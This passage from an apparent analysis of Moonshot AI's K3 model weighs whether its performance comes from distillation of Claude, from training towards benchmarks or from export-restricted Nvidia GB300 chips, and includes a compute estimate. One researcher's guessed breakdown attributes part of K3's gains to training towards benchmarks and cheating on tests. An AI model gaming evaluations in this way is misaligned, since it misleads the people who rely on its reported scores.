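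Nathan Lambert's general argument also favours Moonshot. If distilled answers mainly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, much of K3's final performance must come from Moonshot's own training. Lambert has long advocated open models, so he too has a stake in how people judge K3.

On the other side, the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted in February, including coding, tool use and multi-step agent tasks, are among those K3 is best known for. This overlap fits distillation, but it is weaker evidence because nearly every developer was trying to improve the same skills.

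The Decoder suggests that K3's weaknesses in mathematics and cyber skills, where it lags far behind the leading models, could also be a sign of distillation. This is plausible, because a model would learn little about cyberattacks from a teacher model that refuses to discuss them. But Moonshot may have included little cyber material in its training data, as one user in thezvi's collection suggests other developers have done. Anthropic also says that distilled models can gain cyber skills from exchanges that hardly mention the subject, so a gap in those skills is harder to interpret.

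The researcher Gavin Leech has offered the most detailed public guess, which thezvi reproduces. He attributed 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains to distillation from Claude: 3 points to imitating its answers, 5 to having frontier models grade Moonshot's synthetic data, and 7 to using them to choose the best of several answers. He attributed another 10% to innovations that Western developers didn't already have, 10% to real improvements on unfamiliar tasks, and the remaining 65% to training towards benchmarks and common uses, and to cheating on the tests.

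Leech measured none of this, and his 10% for innovation leaves out most of the effect of Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals because he assumed that Western developers had equivalents. Still, his breakdown suggests that K3's scores may owe more to training for particular tasks than to either distillation or architecture.

### The alleged use of restricted chips

More compute is a third possible explanation for K3's performance. Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls restrict in China, and had also used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. The government has not published its evidence for this claim or for the distillation claim.

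A fairly small number of these chips could have pre-trained K3. A GB300 can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training achieved 40% of that rate, 2,000 chips would supply the 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second assumed above and could complete K3's pre-training in 56 days. If K3 trained on as many tokens per active parameter as K2, the same chips would need about six months. Moonshot would also have needed chips for reinforcement learning and for serving its customers.

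A few days after K3's launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it did not have enough chips to meet demand. That makes a large hidden supply of chips less likely, but the company could have had access to a training cluster abroad that it couldn't use to serve customers.

More chips would have let Moonshot train on more tokens, run more reinforcement learning or finish sooner. They would not change the claimed 2.5-fold efficiency gain, which compares the two recipes by how many operations they need. However, someone who underestimated Moonshot's chip supply would also underestimate K3's training compute and so overestimate the model's efficiency. Moonshot could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of training tokens and the hardware it used.
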